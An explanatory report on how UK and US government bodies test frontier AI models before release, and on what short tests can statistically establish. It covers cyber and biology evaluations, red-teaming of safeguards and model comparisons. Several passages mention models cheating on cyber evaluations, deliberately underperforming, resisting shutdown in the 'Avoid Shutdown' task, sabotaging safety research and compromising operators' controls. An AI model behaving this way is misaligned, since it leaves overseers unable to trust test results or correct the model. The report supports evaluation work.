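# What resource-limited government tests can and cannot establish about frontier model risk

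## How a government test of a frontier model works

Governments test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Much of this testing is pre-deployment, meaning it happens before the developer releases the model. The two best-known testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small center in the US Department of Commerce. Both depend on developers' consent and work around their release dates, and a test often lasts only days or weeks. It produces scores, transcripts and expert opinions about one version of one model. Ministers, developers and the public want a broader judgement about risk, and how far the scores can support one depends heavily on how the testers obtained them.

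### Who tests, and on what terms

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its access therefore depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House briefly interrupted that access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a newspaper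 report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is longer than some pre-deployment tests.

The American body was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed an executive order telling the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The center has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

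The center's access is also voluntary. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

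The two bodies look for roughly the same dangers. In 2024 the British institute gave priority to misuse, above all help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also tested how well safeguards held up, whether models could act for long stretches without human oversight, and effects on society such as manipulating people's beliefs. The American center has concentrated on national security. Its work covers cyber and biological capabilities and, more recently, chemistry. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) through a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark should help agencies determine the risk of models in chemistry applications.

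### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when instructed, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do without being told to. The "Avoid Shutdown" task in the joint British and American test of OpenAI's model o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) measures capability, although its name could suggest propensity. The model, working as an agent (a system that takes a series of actions with software tools), must make sure that a program writes a certain value to a file after the agent itself has stopped running, while an adversary may try to prevent it. Because the agent is following instructions, success is evidence of skill with a command line but not of any inclination to resist shutdown. A propensity evaluation would give the model an ordinary job and record whether it interfered with a shutdown that nobody had asked it to prevent.

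*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term "control incident" for what such a test is meant to catch early. It defines this as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. Most of the published government work from 2024, including the whole o1 exercise, concerned capability rather than control incidents.

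Capability tests differ mainly in how much human labour they take. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its practice in 2024, starts with automated tests. The model answers questions in a field such as biology, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Staff calibrate the grader against scores from human experts. These tests are quick and broad, but they do not resemble how people use a model, and the institute advises against basing strong claims on them alone.

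Agent tests are a more demanding kind of automated test. The testers connect the model to software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools, a prompting procedure and some help in recovering from errors. In cybersecurity, the usual format is the "capture the flag" challenge, borrowed from hacking competitions. The agent must break into a target computer system and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is simple because testers only need to check whether the agent produced the string.

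In expert red-teaming, a specialist works with the model for an extended period. The specialist may follow the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model can get. This gives a much more detailed picture than a benchmark score, but it covers fewer areas, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

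Studies of human users, or uplift studies, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They come closest to measuring what a government cares about, which is whether the model makes a would-be attacker more capable. They also help determine what score on a cheaper test should cause concern. But they are slow and need careful design, and their tasks must be harmless while still showing how much the model would help with harmful ones. The institute therefore does not consider them practical for every danger.

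All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, train the model further on the subject, get around its safeguards and build better scaffolding. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated user might. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

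### The o1 test of December 2024

US AISI and UK AISI had access to an early version of o1 for a limited period before OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, but they helped each other with method and interpretation, and they gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. The model is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the exercise is still worth following because the institutes set out their procedure stage by stage.

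Staff began with trial runs on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that might be limiting the model's performance. They then changed prompts and test environments to address what they had found, and ran the full set of evaluations. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development tasks, worked to make the faults less frequent, and ran the full set again. They reviewed the new results before writing the report.

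The faults were mostly in how the model used tools. An agent test runs as a loop. The testers' software sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies, and the software turns the reply into a command, runs it in an isolated virtual environment and adds the output to the record. If the software cannot turn the reply into a command, the agent loses a step, even if its idea was good. The early version of o1 had trouble with both tool calls and output format, so the testers adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They acknowledged that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests. On a family of tasks called "Bugged Tools", in which the agent has to notice when a tool is giving wrong output, o1 succeeded in 24% of single attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. The tool-calling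 faults are one possible cause of this gap, but the report does not explain it.

The tests covered cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. For comparison, the testers ran the same tasks on several models already on the market, including o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the cyber domain, US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The main measure, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. It gives higher scores than the single-attempt success rate. For example, a model with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt will solve a challenge within ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). o1 scored 45% on Pass@10, compared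 with 35% for the best reference model. The single-attempt averages were 35% and 30%.

The ten-point gap comes to 18 of the 40 challenges solved against 14, with a standard error of about eight points on each score. The evidence of a difference is stronger than it looks from those errors, because all the models faced the same challenges and o1 solved every one that any reference model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The time that the first human team had needed for each challenge in the competition gave a rough measure of difficulty, and no model solved any challenge that had taken that team longer than 75 minutes. Specialists from US AISI, CISA and the NSA also read the transcripts and gave their opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak.

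UK AISI ran a separate suite of 47 cyber challenges. It kept 32 of them private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. Within ten attempts, o1 solved 79% of the tasks at the "technical non-expert" level, slightly fewer than the best reference model, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 90%. The report gives conflicting scores for the next level, that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Its summary says o1 matched the best reference model at 46%, but its detailed results give o1 36% and the reference model 46%. Few tasks were above apprentice level, only two required an expert, and none required the abilities of a state.

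For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks with a baseline from PhD-level experts. Without outside tools, o1 fell short of the experts in every category tested except reading data tables. With a programming environment and some standard biology software, it came close to expert level on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On molecular cloning, it matched the experts when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 trials. UK AISI also tested o1's biological capabilities but withheld its findings.

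The third domain was o1's usefulness in building software and other AI systems. US AISI gave it nine machine-learning problems, scored so that 0% was the unimproved starting solution and 100% was the best human result. It averaged 48%, against 49% for the best reference model. In the British tests, o1 succeeded in half of its single attempts at software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the best reference model. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at machine-learning tasks. Overall, o1 performed near the level of models already available, with a lead on one cyber benchmark. The report carries a disclaimer that nobody should read its results as showing whether a system is safe or appropriate to release.

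### Time, money and the American testing window

Time was short in the o1 exercise, and UK AISI had planned for that in general. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing in 2024, with worrying or surprising results in one tier triggering the next:

| Tier | Content | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas, to spot possible concerns quickly | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
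| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand for the particular model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, and sometimes studies of human users | Several weeks |

The institute called this arrangement a work in progress and an ideal end state. The scheme saves effort only if the light tests trigger a warning when they should, and the institute listed as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher tier. To save time once a model arrives, the institute's staff design and review the experiments in advance. They also draft the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. Only the final prompts and settings have to wait for the model.

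A testing body's budget limits how much of this it can do. As of November 2026, the US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million. The US center has also lost staff, has no permanent leader (the head of NIST is also its acting director), and has stopped publishing its reports.

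Since the summer of 2026 the United States has had a second testing route that largely bypasses the center. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a voluntary framework, with NIST in a consulting role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days are therefore counted back from that limited release, which may come well before the public one. The order expressly rules out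 using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the framework was complete by its August deadline. The administration had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell from public information which models the framework covered. In July, the Congressional Research Service had warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria too narrowly, and had said the review period might prove too short. The benchmark does not cover biological and chemical dangers. US government pre-deployment tests for those dangers still depend on the center's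 agreements with developers.

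## What a short test can establish when it finds something

A shortage of testing time weakens failures more than successes. A model has an ability if it can do the task under some way of running it, so one valid success proves the ability. If a model breaks into a practice network on the second day of testing, the result is as strong as it would be after six months. Two days of failure would show only that the testers' own methods did not work, and a third day might have gone differently.

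The same point can be put in symbols. Let E be every way of running the model that a capable user could devise, including prompts, tools and extra training. Let T be the smaller set of methods that the testers had time to try, and s(e) the model's success rate under method e. Then:

max s(e) over T ≤ max s(e) over E

The left side is what the testers measure and the right side is what the model can do. More staff and time enlarge T and may raise the left side, but testers cannot tell from the measurement how far apart the two sides are. A score is therefore a lower bound, except that testers estimate s(e) from a limited number of attempts, so luck can push the measured rate above the true one. Even then, the successful attempts still prove that the model can do the task.

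Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task "conclusively establishes" an ability, but that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Their main example is a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of memory flaw. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several, so the 5% was far from its limit.

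They conclude that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. They think this matters less for misuse, where testers need to find only what human attackers could get out of the model, than for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit. They also see limits to what a success proves. A model that answers 60% of a standard question set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that score may not predict how it would perform in a real attack.

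A short government test can find more than dangers so plain that any competent tester would see them at once. The British and American bodies have published specific findings, including a measured jump in ability, rankings of models against one another, and faults in safeguards that developers then repaired.

### A jump in ability: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack through a long chain of steps. A range called "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company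 network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Three complete attacks in ten attempts prove that the model could carry out an attack of this kind, but they give only a rough estimate of how reliably it could do so. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

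Mythos Preview failed to solve a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. This caution proved justified within weeks, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a later stage of development) solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is only weak evidence of improvement, because two versions that each succeeded about 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But solving Cooling Tower even once shows that the newer checkpoint can do it.

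Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provided an outside check in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The check is not fully independent, because the index includes AISI's challenges and ranges. But much of the jump came from benchmarks that other groups had built, so the finding does not rest on AISI's tests alone.

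Epoch AI's estimate also applies to the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, but AISI's first results came from an earlier checkpoint. Epoch AI judged that checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it put about three months ahead of trend. So AISI was right that it had seen a step up, and its first results understated the capabilities of the version that Anthropic's partners used.

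The index mostly measures the ability to exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI was unsure how large the advance had been in finding new ones. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a much stronger model or greater spending, since Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In the code library curl, which its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

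A success is enough to show that a model can find vulnerabilities. Any claim that a model can do something its predecessors could not is open to more doubt, because it also depends on the older models having failed, and that failure is only as convincing as the effort someone put into getting them to succeed.

### Comparisons between models

A common use of short tests is to compare a new model with known ones. The US center has done this mainly with Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In April 2026 the center, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own figures had implied a lag of about two months.

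The estimate uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI used results from 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek gives it about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400)). DeepSeek's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

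CAISI took several precautions that make the comparison more credible. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and gave the models equal token budgets and the same scaffolding. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. Some of the results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
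|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, but some outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek trailed badly on both tests with unpublished tasks but stayed close on several public ones. One would expect this pattern if public questions had leaked into its training data, but it does not prove that they did. DeepSeek also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, and the mathematics test was so easy for all three models that it could hardly have separated them. If the tests on which DeepSeek trailed were simply harder, much of the same pattern would appear without any leak.

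The lag also depends on which abilities CAISI counts. Its method gives each model a single score that weights five subject areas equally. On cyber tasks alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed worse than a weaker model that was seven months older. A lag of "eight months" therefore applies only to the tests used to calculate it.

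For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the two governments' results agree more closely. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its report 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6, released in February, in cyber ability. AISI found that the model also matched Opus 4.6 on a separate set of 70 short cyber tasks, but did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the longer ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has so few of them. Since the two teams used largely different tests, their shared match with Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark.

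The UK-US test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was even quicker. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment appeared on 23 July, in time to inform anyone preparing for the weights release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

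The assessment is explicitly preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone because the model's hosting limited what the testers could run. The GLM-5.2 score is also slightly uncertain, since CAISI had reported 21.4% for it on ExploitBench two weeks earlier and the joint assessment does not explain the difference. The ranking still holds because Kimi K3 led by eight points and was also ahead on the range, but small differences between such scores deserve little weight.

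Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. That one attempt shows that the model can carry out the whole attack in this setting, which its average of 17 steps would not have suggested. If the testers had made only five of the ten attempts, chosen at random, they would have had a 50% chance of missing the success.

### Weaknesses that developers then fixed

Short tests are especially well suited to showing that safeguards fail, because developers need safeguards to stop every attack and a single successful one shows that they don't. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two such projects. In one, in July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent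 was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

At first the CAISI team thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, the team found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They were hardly a gross hazard, since even the team that found them misjudged them at first. A slightly shorter investigation could have ended with a reassuring conclusion.

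The British work tested safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. In repeated rounds, AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its product, its policy enforcement and the way it trained its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Some attacks could still get past the whole system, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

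This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting that the problems were fixed. But the account also admits serious faults in its products, which a company has little reason to invent. The British project is less useful as evidence about short tests because it lasted months, with meetings about once a week and unusually deep access. OpenAI says that continuing work of this kind can yield more than a single test before release. The American case is closer to an ordinary test, although the CAISI team also had early access to the product.

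Short tests can still detect fairly subtle failures in safeguards. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. Yet it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose. A test with only openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much better than they were.

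An agency that does not specialize in testing AI can sometimes find a weakness. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the products' safeguards. This establishes that the safeguards failed in those cases. Measuring how much the plans would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere takes a different kind of study.

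### How a positive finding can mislead

A success proves an ability only under the conditions of the test, and practice targets are often easier than real ones. AISI's ranges had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. AISI therefore limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The Kimi K3 assessment adds that The Last Ones was deliberately built with a path to the goal, which a real network may not have.

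Leaked questions are a more basic problem, because a model that saw an answer in training may only be remembering it. Private tasks such as PortBench guard against this. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. As with DeepSeek, the difference could come from leaked questions, the type of task, or both, but the result shows that GLM-5.2's public scores did not carry over to work it had not seen.

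Grading can also measure the wrong thing. CAISI's biology safeguards test, for example, scores whether a model complies with a sensitive request and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. The higher compliance it found in GLM-5.2 is good evidence of weaker refusals but little evidence of how useful the answers would be. A model may also get credit without doing the intended task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcript before treating a surprising success as valid.

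Faulty tasks can also make models look more alike than they are. In the CyberGym benchmark, models must crash a program by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but Epoch AI found that about 5% of the task descriptions were too vague to identify which one. If even a perfect model cannot score 100%, the best models' scores cluster near the highest achievable score. Epoch AI thinks such near-maximum scores were one reason some observers saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

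Unequal elicitation is the hardest of these problems to detect, because every score may be accurate. On the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, a prompt supplied by Z.ai changed scores by 5–10%. With a weaker prompt, CAISI could have reported a larger gap without making any grading mistakes. For its cyber comparison, AISI says it did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly, so the true lag may be shorter than the four to seven months it reported. Safeguards can have a similar effect. CAISI switched off the external filters on the US models to measure their full ability but left every model's trained refusals in place, so a model that refused more often could lose marks for reasons unrelated to skill.

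These faults weaken a ranking of models more than a claim that one model can do a task. Better elicitation of another model can shrink or reverse a reported lead, but it cannot undo a success the first model achieved legitimately.

### Claims that a short test can support

The firmest claim a short test can support is that a particular version of a model can perform a stated task under stated conditions. Such a result refutes any safety argument that depends on the model being unable to do the task. It also sets a minimum for protective measures. Barnett and Thiergart argue that security must at least guard against the abilities a model has demonstrated, and that nobody can say how much further it needs to go. After April 2026, for instance, a company with a weakly defended network had reason to prepare for automated attacks, even though AISI could not say how often they would succeed.

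A short test can also rank models on named tasks as of a given date, if the testers fix the tasks in advance and give each model comparable help. Such rankings go out of date quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and within weeks Kimi K3 had beaten it on cyber tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that by 17 September CAISI ranked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first among open-weight models on cyber ability.

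When a short test breaks a safeguard, it establishes that a specific protection failed against a specific attack. Repeating the attack after a repair can show whether the repair worked. The number of faults found is a poor guide to the number remaining. The effort needed to find the next one is more informative, so AISI's observation that late attacks on OpenAI's safeguards took great skill is more useful than the count of a dozen reports. AISI also had inside information and protection from account bans, so some of the faults it found would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

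NIST lists published reports on only a few of the US center's more than 40 evaluations, so the public cannot tell how often short tests find something important.

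## How much a test that finds nothing proves

A negative result means that a test did not find the dangerous ability or behaviour it was designed to detect. No number of failures proves that a model cannot do a task, but failures do lower the estimated probability of a danger, or put an upper bound on how often it plausibly occurs. Ordinary statistical methods can quantify both.

### What a run of failures rules out

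Suppose a model shows a dangerous behaviour in a fixed share p of trials, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no such behaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives the upper limit:

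(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper limit on the rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 297 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

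Ten attempts is a realistic number for an expensive test. AISI gave models ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate as high as one in four. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that treats a model as dangerous once it gets more than 25% of a benchmark right. They ask whether a score of 24.9% would then be harmless and 25.1% risky, and argue that testers should compare a range of plausible scores with the threshold. Even a score of zero needs such a range. Ten failures in ten attempts do not rule out a true success rate above 25%, but an eleventh failure would, because it lowers the top of the range to 24%.

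The 297 trials in the table match the number of scenarios in a 2026 AISI test for sabotage of safety research. A limit of 1% still allows up to 10,000 events in every million uses, and a popular model handles a great many requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses would not appear in any of the 297 trials 99.7% of the time, but it would still occur about ten times in a million uses.

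Low rates matter for abilities too, because an attacker can usually try again. If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance.

The "95%" means that if the rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such tests would have found at least one event. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Working out the probability of danger after a clean result also requires an estimate of how likely the danger was before the test.

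### Why repeated attempts count for less

The formula assumes independent trials, but agent tests often repeat a small number of tasks. If a model lacks some piece of knowledge that a task requires, it will probably fail every time, and the tenth failure adds little to the first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. With k tasks, m attempts at each, and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same task, it is

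n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty tasks with ten attempts each make 300 trials. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones. The upper limit after a test that finds nothing then rises from 1% to about 5%.

| Correlation within a task | Effective trials out of 300 | 95% upper limit after a clean run |
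|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The effective sample size describes the uncertainty of an average score and is only a rough guide for a test with no successes. A more detailed calculation uses a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a limit of 3.4%. Both this limit and the one based on the effective sample size are well above the 1% obtained by counting all 300 attempts as independent.

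Strong correlation seems to be common in agent tests. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model fitted the results better than one that ignored these differences between tasks. Luettgau and colleagues do not publish a correlation coefficient, so the 0.5 above is only an illustration. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found more variation than independent trials would produce, both on competition mathematics and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark.

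Separate tasks can also resemble one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray point out that test prompts are often not independent, and they group similar prompts to correct for this. Testers may learn little more from thirty rewordings of one attack on a model's safeguards than from a handful of different attacks.

Under the effective-sample-size formula, repeating each task ten times as often, for 3,000 attempts in total, would raise the effective number of trials only from 55 to 59. Running 300 unrelated tasks once each would give 300 effective trials with the same number of attempts as the original test. But new tasks take expert time to write and check, while repeats take only computing, so a team with few staff has a reason to add repeats even though they are less informative.

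### From a clean test to a probability of danger

Bayes' rule combines the result of a test with the chance of danger before it, called the prior. The other number it needs is the test's sensitivity, the chance that the test finds a danger that is really there. Take 1,000 models of which 100 are dangerous, a prior of 10%, and a test with a sensitivity of 50% and no false alarms. The test catches 50 of the dangerous models and misses the other 50, and all 900 harmless models pass. Of the 950 models with a clean result, 50 are dangerous, or 5.3%. In general, with prior π and sensitivity s,

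P(danger after a clean result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

| Sensitivity | Remaining chance of danger, prior 10% | Remaining chance of danger, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

False alarms make a clean result less informative because fewer harmless models pass, so dangerous models make up a larger share of those that do. A model can set off a false alarm by cheating on a dangerous task or remembering a leaked answer. If 20% of harmless models set off false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 5.3% to 6.5% at 50% sensitivity.

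More trials raise sensitivity only up to a point. Let h be the chance that the testers' methods can bring out the dangerous ability at all, and r the model's success rate per attempt when they can. Then

s = h × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

If the testers' methods have a 50% chance of being able to reveal a capability the model has (h), and each attempt with methods that can work has a 10% chance of success (r), ten independent attempts give a sensitivity of 33%. A clean result then lowers a 10% prior probability that the model has the capability to 7%. A hundred attempts raise the sensitivity to almost 50%, and a clean result lowers the probability to 5.3%. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the methods would never work in the remaining cases. Too little computing, restricted access and deliberate underperformance by the model can all lower h.

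The same problem affects a test by a second body. If two bodies each run a test with 50% sensitivity and miss dangers independently, two clean results reduce a 10% prior probability of danger to 2.7%. If they always miss the same dangers, perhaps because they use the same prompts and tools, the second clean result leaves the probability at 5.3%, the same as after the first.

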